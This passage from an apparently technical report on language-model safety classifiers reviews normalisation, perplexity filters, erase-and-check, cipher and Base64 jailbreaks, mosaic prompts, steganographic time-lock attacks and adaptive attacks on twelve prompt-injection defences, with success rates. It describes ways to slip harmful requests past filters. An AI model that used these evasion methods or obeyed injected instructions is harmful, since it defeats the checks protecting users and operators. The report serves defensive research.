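*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw and the cleaned text and raising an alert when cleaning has removed control characters. Blocking a request when either version scores above the threshold prevents cleaning from hiding a harmful request that the classifier would have caught in the raw text. It also requires two classifier runs and adds false positives. If each version has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the combined rate can reach 0.1%. Raising an alert just because the two versions differ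 would produce far more false positives, because it would flag ordinary Persian text.

### How much cleaning helps

Few studies seem to have measured how cleaning text first affects guard models, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, report one test on a Polish safety classifier built by their company, Billennium. Their cleaning step handles look-alike characters, spaced letters and digits used as letters. On altered text, it prevented two-thirds of the verdict changes that the alterations caused and raised macro F1 by 6.9 percentage points. Macro F1 reflects both misses and false alarms and gives each harm category equal weight. The company tested its own model, which had already seen altered text in training, so the gain for another classifier could be larger or smaller.

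The results for AI-text detectors are clearer. In Shill and Nandi's test, cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents that contained zero-width characters. It also reduced false alarms. One detector, set to flag 1% of ordinary human texts, flagged 98% of human texts when they contained added zero-width characters, but 1% after they were cleaned. People can pick up invisible characters by copying text from a web page, so a classifier that reacts to them may block harmless users as well as miss attackers.

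Cleaning can't reverse a change of wording. Shill and Nandi also replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, and the cleaning restored none of those documents. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found a similar limit with a model that chooses between fixed options, where an attack succeeds if it changes the model's choice. Their cleaning program reduced the success of the attacks it was built for by 72%, but it reduced the success of injected sentences with new wording by only 27%.

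Developers also have to decide whether to clean the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning works better when applied only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data removes altered examples the detector could learn from. The study's cleaning steps strip all accents, which turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), and a content filter could easily misjudge the result.

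### Changing how the classifier reads

A defender can instead leave the text unchanged and make the classifier less dependent on exact tokens, for example by having it read bytes, the small units in which computers store text. "Carpet" takes six bytes. Replacing its "a" with the two-byte Cyrillic "а" leaves the other five bytes unchanged, whereas a token-based classifier may lose the token for the whole word.

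Heavier changes are still a problem for byte-based classifiers. A zero-width space takes three bytes, so putting one after every letter turns the six bytes of "carpet" into 24, three-quarters of them noise. Byte sequences are also longer than token sequences. If an average token covers four letters, a byte-based classifier processes four times as many units, and the part of a standard language model that compares every unit with every other takes 16 times as much computation.

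Another option is to vary the tokenisation during training. "Carpet" is sometimes one token and sometimes split into "car" and "pet", always with the same label, so the classifier can learn that the splits are equivalent. This leaves the user's text unchanged, including Persian and source code. However, it doesn't teach the classifier that a Cyrillic "а" can stand for a Latin one, because the training text still contains only the usual letters.

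### Flagging improbable text

Disguised text often looks strange, and a language model can measure how strange by estimating the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these estimates:

Perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter blocks text above a set value. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 10 garbled ones with a perplexity of 8,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 36, so a filter could easily miss the garbled part. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring the perplexity of short stretches separately.

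*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested an ordinary perplexity filter and a windowed one against attack strings optimised to have low perplexity. Almost all of the strings passed the ordinary filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings and poorly against readable ones. Perplexity filtering may need almost no extra computing, since a model already calculates the probabilities it uses, but it is likely to flag harmless code, web addresses and mathematics.

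Fluent attacks defeat perplexity filtering. In *AutoDAN* (2023), the attack text had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126. To reduce the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer to below 60%, the filter had to block over 90% of normal prompts. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found the same problem with documents planted to spoil the answers of a search-based AI system. The probability that a random planted document had a higher perplexity than a random genuine one was 0.548 in one collection, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.760 in another. Among financial texts it was 0.197, because the planted documents read more smoothly than the genuine ones.

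Some character changes even make text look more predictable. In Shill and Nandi's test, a detector that classifies predictable text as machine-written flagged 98% of human texts with zero-width characters. A perplexity filter that blocks only unpredictable text would therefore have let nearly all of them through. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) adds that perplexity varies so much between ordinary inputs that any single threshold produces many errors, and concludes that a perplexity filter is useful only alongside other defences.

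### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a method with a mathematical guarantee, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Many attacks add a string of tokens to a harmful request to change the classifier's verdict. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the prompt in many ways, runs the classifier on the original and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

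In the simplest case, the attacker adds tokens only at the end. The defender chooses a maximum number, d, and checks the prompt with its last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to d tokens removed. If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of these versions is exactly the request before the attack. If the classifier would have flagged that request, erase-and-check must block the altered one. Therefore:

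Share of attacked requests blocked ≥ share of the same requests blocked without an attack

This holds for every added string up to the maximum length, including strings optimised against the classifier. The defender can calculate the guaranteed rate by testing only plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues obtained guaranteed rates of 92% with a prompted Llama 2 model on 520 requests, and 100% with DistilBERT, a small encoder they fine-tuned, on 120 requests.

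The guarantee covers only added tokens. It says nothing about replaced letters, synonyms or requests reworded from scratch, and nothing about harmful requests that the classifier misses anyway. It also becomes expensive when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows as follows:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth in checks | Checks for n = 100 and d = 20 |
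|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | 1,811 |
| In two blocks anywhere | (n × d)² | Roughly 4 million |
| Separately, anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

With DistilBERT on a powerful graphics processor, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. When the tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, checking for up to two took 0.32 seconds, up to four took 4.59 seconds, and up to six took 28.11 seconds. The test prompts must have been short, because checking a 100-token prompt for up to six such tokens would require more than 1.2 billion checks.

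False positives also increase, since each check is another chance to make a mistake. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless, but removing the end leaves "How do I kill a". If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would raise the rate to about 2%, and 1,811 checks to 84%. Real errors are not independent, because the shortened versions are similar. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts, and it wrongly flagged two of 120 harmless prompts (1.7%) when checking for a block of up to 30 tokens. That rate is over 30 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its production system, though 120 prompts give only a rough estimate.

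Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that lack the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds when attack strings of up to 20 tokens were added at the end. Another version repeatedly removes the token whose removal most raises the harmfulness score. It caught more than 94% of attacks after nine rounds and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. The attack strings in these tests were optimised against DistilBERT alone, so the results don't show how well the faster versions would work against an attacker who knew about the erasing.

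## Encoded requests and the gap between the filter and the model

Text cleaning works when the defender knows in advance how to undo a disguise. An attacker can instead write a request in a cipher, translate it into a language with few speakers, or scatter its parts through a long document. If the prompt explains how to recover the request, a large language model can often follow the explanation, but a smaller, faster classifier often can't.

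A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so no developer can write a decoder for each one. A program can solve such a cipher by counting letters if the text is long, but a one-sentence request has few letters to count. If the prompt includes the key, the guarded model only has to apply it.

Codes made of ordinary words are even harder to notice. Suppose a prompt states that "rain" means red wine and "piano" means a wool carpet, then asks how to get rain out of a piano. The prompt contains no odd characters to normalise and no garbled passages for a perplexity filter to detect. A request can also be split up, with the wine mentioned on one page, the carpet on another and an instruction to combine them at the end. The classifier has to combine the pieces too before it can judge the request.

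Rare languages create a similar gap without any encoding. A large model learns many languages from its training text, but a classifier fine-tuned mainly on English attacks may never have been trained on harmful requests in most of them.

The guarded model also has more opportunity to decode the request, because it can write out the decoded text step by step before it answers, while a typical classifier scores the input in a single pass.

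### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the underlying weakness "mismatched generalisation". A language model first learns from a large and varied body of text, then from a much smaller set of examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. The first stage gives it many skills that the refusal examples never cover, such as reading Base64, so it can carry out a harmful request that relies on one of those skills without having learned to refuse it.

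Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They sent each request in plain text and then in Base64 with an instruction to answer in Base64.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, Base64 | Refusals, Base64 | Unclear, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |

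GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attack because it couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 could read it, but its refusal training did not fully carry over to Base64 requests. With ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude's were unclear. Wei and colleagues predicted that later models might learn to read ROT13 and that each new skill would give attackers something else to exploit.

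These models and percentages are long out of date, but more skilled models are still more exposed to encoded requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the 2023 test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks got a harmful answer from it. Adding two other techniques to Base64 raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 34% to 56%, and a longer combination raised it to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for the same explanation, using combinations of attacks that a model can resist one at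 a time.

Mismatched generalisation originally described a gap within one model, between what it can do and what it has learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues extended the idea to filters, arguing for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Otherwise, they wrote, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

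A classifier can block encoded text without decoding it if it learns to treat ciphers as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. This approach produces more false positives on harmless encoded text, and it fails when an encoded request looks like ordinary text.

Requests split into pieces got past Anthropic's earlier input classifier, even though it was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and not a small encoder, so a larger classifier narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The pieces often become easier to detect once the guarded model starts to reassemble them in its answer. For standard encodings, a more capable classifier may be enough. In the small test described earlier, a prompted model caught every Base64 attack.

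### What a disguise costs the attacker

Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic as harmful, regardless of its quality. But having to decode a request may make a model's answer worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. According to Zhu and colleagues, the 2025 study that formalised the idea found losses ranging from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack.

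In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced a model's accuracy. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the damage is larger than it looks:

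Share of ability kept = (score under attack − 25) ÷ (74.2 − 25)

By this measure, Claude Opus 4 kept about 15% of its ability under the more damaging attack and 49% under the other. Answers under the more damaging attack would have been only slightly better than guesses. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find others that preserve more of the model's ability. Both attacks had to hide the answer from a second classifier. An attacker who faces only an input classifier can ask for a plain answer, which would probably reduce the model's ability less.

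Zhu and colleagues followed in May 2026 with a much broader test of 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models and five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length before answering, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

Much of the difference came from how well the models decoded the prompts. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, accuracy and decoding success had a correlation of 0.79. Accuracy also fell more when attacks added more text to the prompt and when questions required more reasoning. The average loss across models was 12.0% on questions that mainly test recall and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

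However, the 7.7% average includes many attacks that a current classifier would have stopped. Zhu and colleagues also applied each attack to 25 harmful biology requests and checked the resulting exchanges with Anthropic's deployed classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. In this test, an attack succeeds if the classifier doesn't block the exchange, whether or not the answer is useful.

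| Kind of attack | Exchanges that passed the classifier | Accuracy lost on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which an algorithm optimises against the classifier | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The next most effective attack at low cost | 84% on two of three models | 10–14% |
| The most effective complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other attacks | Near 0% | Varied widely |

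Ciphers that get past the classifier therefore still make the model's answers worse. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has so little effect on the answers probably because it leaves the question undisguised and adds text that misleads the classifier but that the guarded model can ignore. The evidence that jailbreaks now barely reduce answer quality is much stronger for attacks on the classifier itself than for obfuscation.

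Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and classifier. With only 25 requests, a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 99%. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, which requires an answer key. An attacker could do the same with practice questions, but not with the question they want answered.

Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a ten-step task 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowered its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, that would fall to 27%, though an attacker who could check each step and retry would do better. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse.

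Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on lost capability to argue that a model is safe unless they have measured the loss for the particular model, attack and task. That seems right, since the losses range from almost none to nearly total.

### Filtering by meaning

Measurements like these apply to particular models and attacks, but several theoretical papers examine whether any filter could catch every harmful request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges text by its meaning cannot.

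The argument starts from the fact that language models read and write computer programs. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever print the word "carpet". A user submits a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and prints "carpet" if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. To classify this program correctly, the filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical problem that has been open since 1742.

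Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the difficulty. Any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. If a policy forbids programs because of what they do, no filter can apply it to every program without error.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because prompts have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. They point to the long struggle to detect malicious software as evidence that the problem is hard anyway. Still, most requests to a chatbot are not programs, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter would misjudge those that are.

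Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make that last point precise for filters on a model's answers. They show that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. Otherwise, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, though these can still be extremely rare. For example, a filter that failed only on texts longer than a billion characters would make infinitely many mistakes, but no user would ever encounter one.

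Amer and colleagues therefore stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They recommend that a policy specify what error rate is acceptable, for what use and against what kind of attacker. If the policy is undecidable, no filter can guarantee that a system will never produce a certain kind of content.

Glukhov and colleagues' other main theorem does apply to texts of limited length, but it too concerns answers. It has three premises:

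- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse the code.
- If the policy forbids a text, it also forbids every coded version that the user can read.

For any permitted answer, such as "The carpet is clean," some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. Any permitted answer could therefore be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows must allow everything or block everything.

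The impossibility result depends on treating a possible disguise as an actual one. It also allows a code built around one particular pair of texts, and such a code already contains the forbidden information. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know in advance which answers a filter permits and would need a more general code. According to Amer and colleagues, the impossibility also arises because the policy depends on what the reader can decode. A filter can exactly enforce a policy that instead forbids a fixed set of texts of limited length.

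Glukhov and colleagues say that this theorem does not extend to filters on requests. Encoded requests are different because the guarded model needs the key to read them, so the key must be in the prompt or in what the model already knows. An input classifier with the same knowledge and enough computing power could decode the request too.

This defence fails when a user splits a task across separate conversations, a technique Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Someone planning a surprise party could ask for a cake recipe in one conversation, an invitation in another and a believable excuse for the guest of honour in a third. Even a highly capable filter can't detect the party if it reads each conversation separately.

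This attack is limited by the user's own knowledge, because the user has to know how to divide the task into harmless parts and how to combine the results. In the extreme case, a model that supplied only single letters would not help someone who didn't already know what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues say that the practical risk must be assessed case by case. They recommend using conventional security measures, such as restricting access and monitoring users, alongside filters.

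### Filters with less computing power than the model

Input classifiers are useful largely because they are fast. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this speed can itself be a weakness. Their main theorem assumes that:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the guarded model.
- The filter must let nearly all harmless prompts through, and those prompts vary a great deal.
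- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

Under these assumptions, there is a language model for which someone can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The puzzle in the proof relies on repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 and keeping only the remainder after division by 77 gives 4. Repeating this gives 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth result is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that 2^1,024 leaves the same remainder as 2^4, which is 16. If 77 is replaced with a product of two enormous primes, the person who chose the primes can still use this shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and more computers don't help. Cryptographers believe this but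 have not proved it, so the theorem has to assume it.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. Text can hide them because a writer makes many arbitrary choices, such as between "carpet" and "rug", and each choice can carry a little information. Ball and colleagues prove that these choices can look random to any filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle. The guarded model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

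No ordinary chatbot is built to do this. The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model is vulnerable, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave contrivedly. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and give the example of a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That precedent is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a similar attack on language models is or how much it would cost.

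*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports a related weakness in unmodified commercial models. Its attack uses the difference in resources between filter and model but does not need the specially built model in the proof. The guarantee that no fast filter can succeed applies to the theoretical construction and does not automatically extend to the attack on commercial models.

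The theorem also applies to a cascade of classifiers. If a fast first stage can't distinguish the hidden requests from harmless ones, it sends them to the slower second stage no more often than it sends harmless prompts. In Anthropic's system, about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage, so roughly 90% of such requests would never be checked by it.

The theorem does not cover a filter with about as much computing power as the model it guards. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter unattractive because a developer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. Their argument is less convincing when the developer generally trusts the model and wants a second check on a few dangerous topics, though the check would still roughly double the computation.

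The theorem also assumes that the filter can't access the guarded model's internal calculations, but probes like those for Gemini can. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety, which is an argument for safeguards inside the model, though they don't prove that internal safeguards would work.

Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with far more time than the model fails, for the same reason that an eavesdropper can't read encrypted messages. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) continues this line of work by analysing filters with limited computing power around models whose safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out.

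Ball and colleagues' result complements the one about undecidable policies. Amer and colleagues note that a perfect filter can exist in principle even when no efficient one does. Efficiency is the more relevant limit for an input classifier, which has to decide in a fraction of a second.

### Finite sets of guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, makes the broadest claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, described the paper in its announcement as proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

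Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
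2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program is short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced it, and the statement would be false. So the checker can never accept a proof of the statement, even where it is true.

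Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "carpet", there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and the theorem applies to them, but a simple text search catches every one. The proof also relies on a program that can list the forbidden prompts one by one, which presupposes a way to recognise them.

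Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. One part of that proof covers the case in which short programs can produce every forbidden prompt. The statement about program length is then false, and Vassilev counts the fact that the checker does not accept it as confirming the theorem, although a correct checker should not accept a false statement. Because the number of possible prompts is limited, a table listing the correct verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. Such a filter is logically possible, though the table would be too large to build.

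Every practical guardrail may still have a prompt that defeats it. Real policies forbid meanings rather than words, and Vassilev lists many ways ambiguous language can hide a harmful purpose. These examples and the record of successful attacks support his conclusion better than the proof does.

Even if the proof were valid, it would not show how hard such prompts are to find, how often they would work or whether the answers would be useful. Vassilev himself says it gives attackers no method for constructing them. He recommends that developers search for new attacks before others find them, update their guardrails continuously and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, he hopes to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Whether a given classifier meets that standard depends on how many attempts an attacker needs and the resources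 each one takes.

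## Attacks that adapt to the classifier

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. The attacker typically changes a request, submits it and uses the result to choose the next change.

### Two conditions at once

Let x be the original request, x′ a changed version of it, and t the classifier's threshold. The attacker needs an x′ that meets two conditions:

1. The classifier's score for x′ is below t.
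2. The guarded model's reply to x′ answers x.

Suppose a service forbids advice on removing red wine from a wool carpet. A direct question about the stain would get a useful answer from the guarded model if the classifier didn't block it. "How do I clean things?" would pass the classifier, but the answer would be too general to help. The classifier and the guarded model both respond to the meaning of the request, so changes that lower the classifier's score often remove information necessary for a useful answer.

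An attack program can combine the two conditions into one number and try to make it as small as possible:

Total penalty = (1 − w) × penalty for an unhelpful reply + w × penalty for detection

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked their own detector while varying a weight w, between 0 and 1, that sets how much evasion counts. In one series of attacks, the detector caught 80% of the prompts at the lowest weight and 29% at the highest. But the share of prompts that jailbroke the guarded model also fell, from 62% to 21%. The estimated share that both evaded the detector and jailbroke the model barely changed, from 12% to 15%.

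They estimate that share by multiplication:

Evasion success = share of prompts that jailbreak the model × (1 − true-positive rate)

If the true-positive rate is measured on all attack prompts, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the jailbreak success rate is exact only if successful jailbreaks are as likely to pass the detector as failed ones. Because evading the detector conflicts with jailbreaking the model, the prompts that pass may mostly be failed jailbreaks, which would make the product too high. Counting the prompts that both pass the detector and jailbreak the model avoids this problem.

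The conflict is weaker for prompt injection. An instruction to cancel a meeting is harmless if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger hid it in an email. A classifier that receives only the email has little evidence of whether the instruction is an attack, so the attacker may not need to disguise it much.

### Levels of access

Attackers differ in how much they can learn from each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), attackers who see its scores, and attackers who see only its final output. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also considers an attacker who can't inspect the defence but knows how its developers trained it, and can therefore train a similar model to practise on.

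| Access | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with a copy of the classifier could fool it | Strong evidence of robustness, provided the attack was a good one |
| Scores | Attackers can fool it if the service reveals its scores | Some evidence against attackers with the same information or less |
| Block decision alone | An ordinary user could fool it | Little evidence against an attacker who knows more |
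| A similar model to practise on | Keeping the weights secret is not enough | The practice model may have been too different |
| None: old attacks only | It misses attacks that nobody aimed at it | Almost no evidence about adaptive attacks |

The last row describes most published tests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, tests detectors only against published jailbreak prompts and explicitly excludes attackers who adapt. Such a test can still reveal gaps, because missing a well-known attack is a failure even if the attacker doesn't adapt.

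A classifier that resists an attacker who has its weights should also resist one who doesn't, provided the first attacker uses the weights well. Attackers usually use them to compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output. This works well on images, where a program can change each pixel slightly, but text is made of whole tokens, and there may be no token that matches the change the gradient indicates. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text and observe the result. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a text classifier is robust.

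Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. One reason is that secrecy often protects less than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of an image classifier with a built-in attack detector, each on half of the data. They attacked one copy with full access to its weights, and 98% of the resulting images succeeded against the other. Hackett and colleagues used an open model to attack closed detectors, which suggests that attacks on text transfer between models in a similar way.

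### Lessons from image classifiers

Testing a classifier on old attacks measures what share of a fixed list it catches, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If a classifier catches 99% of the possible wordings of a request, someone who tries 100 of them, chosen independently at random, has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. An attacker who learns from each result can do better than random guessing.

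Image recognition researchers met this problem first. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, such as a photograph with changes too small to notice. Several groups had proposed detectors for such images by 2017, and Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images. One caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attack was designed to fool only the image classifier. When they designed the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger on average. The least effective of the ten detectors used a second neural network to spot attacks, which is also how an input classifier works.

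Another detector appeared to work on digit images because their border pixels are almost always blank, and it detected the changes that attacks made to those pixels. On colour photographs, which have no blank borders, it detected no attacks. Fomin's text classifiers had a similar weakness, since they could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Carlini and Wagner's first attempts did not always work. One detector randomly switched off parts of the network several times and checked whether the output stayed the same. It caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They worked out that their penalty for detection was hard to optimise, replaced it and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly robust defence. The detector was still the best of the ten, because fooling it on colour photographs required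 changes about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that seven of nine defences at a leading machine-learning conference relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. This made the attacker's calculations fail but did not eliminate the adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues got past all seven.

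By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some tests also used a loss function that didn't track the attack's success, so an attack could fail even if the optimiser found the best possible value.

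Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. The strength of an adaptive test depends on how well the evaluator understood the defence and how hard they tried to break it, so it is hard to judge from the label "adaptive" alone.

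### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. Most papers test a defence against a fixed set of known prompts, or run a general attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each one.

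| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on generated jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on generated prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on generated prompt injections | 96% |
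| Protect AI Detector | Classifies the text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies the text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifies the text | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a task with a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs an AI agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 89% |

Success means different things in different rows. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, it means that the guarded model gave a harmful answer. For StruQ, it means that the model printed a phrase the attacker chose. The Data Sentinel figure is the guarded model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. The other rows come from AgentDojo, where success means that an AI agent carried out an action the attacker had hidden in the material it was given. An attack on a detector therefore had to both evade the detector and make the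 agent carry out the action.

In the MELON test, knowing the defence's design also helped the attacker. With Llama 3.3 as the guarded model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with it.

### Results for the four detectors

The four text classifiers are the most relevant to this report. One, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary, and the other three are small encoders that their developers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested each classifier with four guarded models on 80 AgentDojo cases.

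| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 90% | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 82% | 82% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 61% | 64% | 49% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. PromptGuard lowered the attack success rate by 6 percentage points with Gemini and not at all with GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard lowered it by 26 to 39 points, a real effect even with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure. The Protect AI Detector seems to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but Nasr and colleagues left some tasks out of that detector's score, so its row is not strictly comparable.

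The Gemini agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a detector but only 39% with PIGuard, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from a strict threshold. With PromptGuard the agent still completed 72%, but PromptGuard gave little protection.

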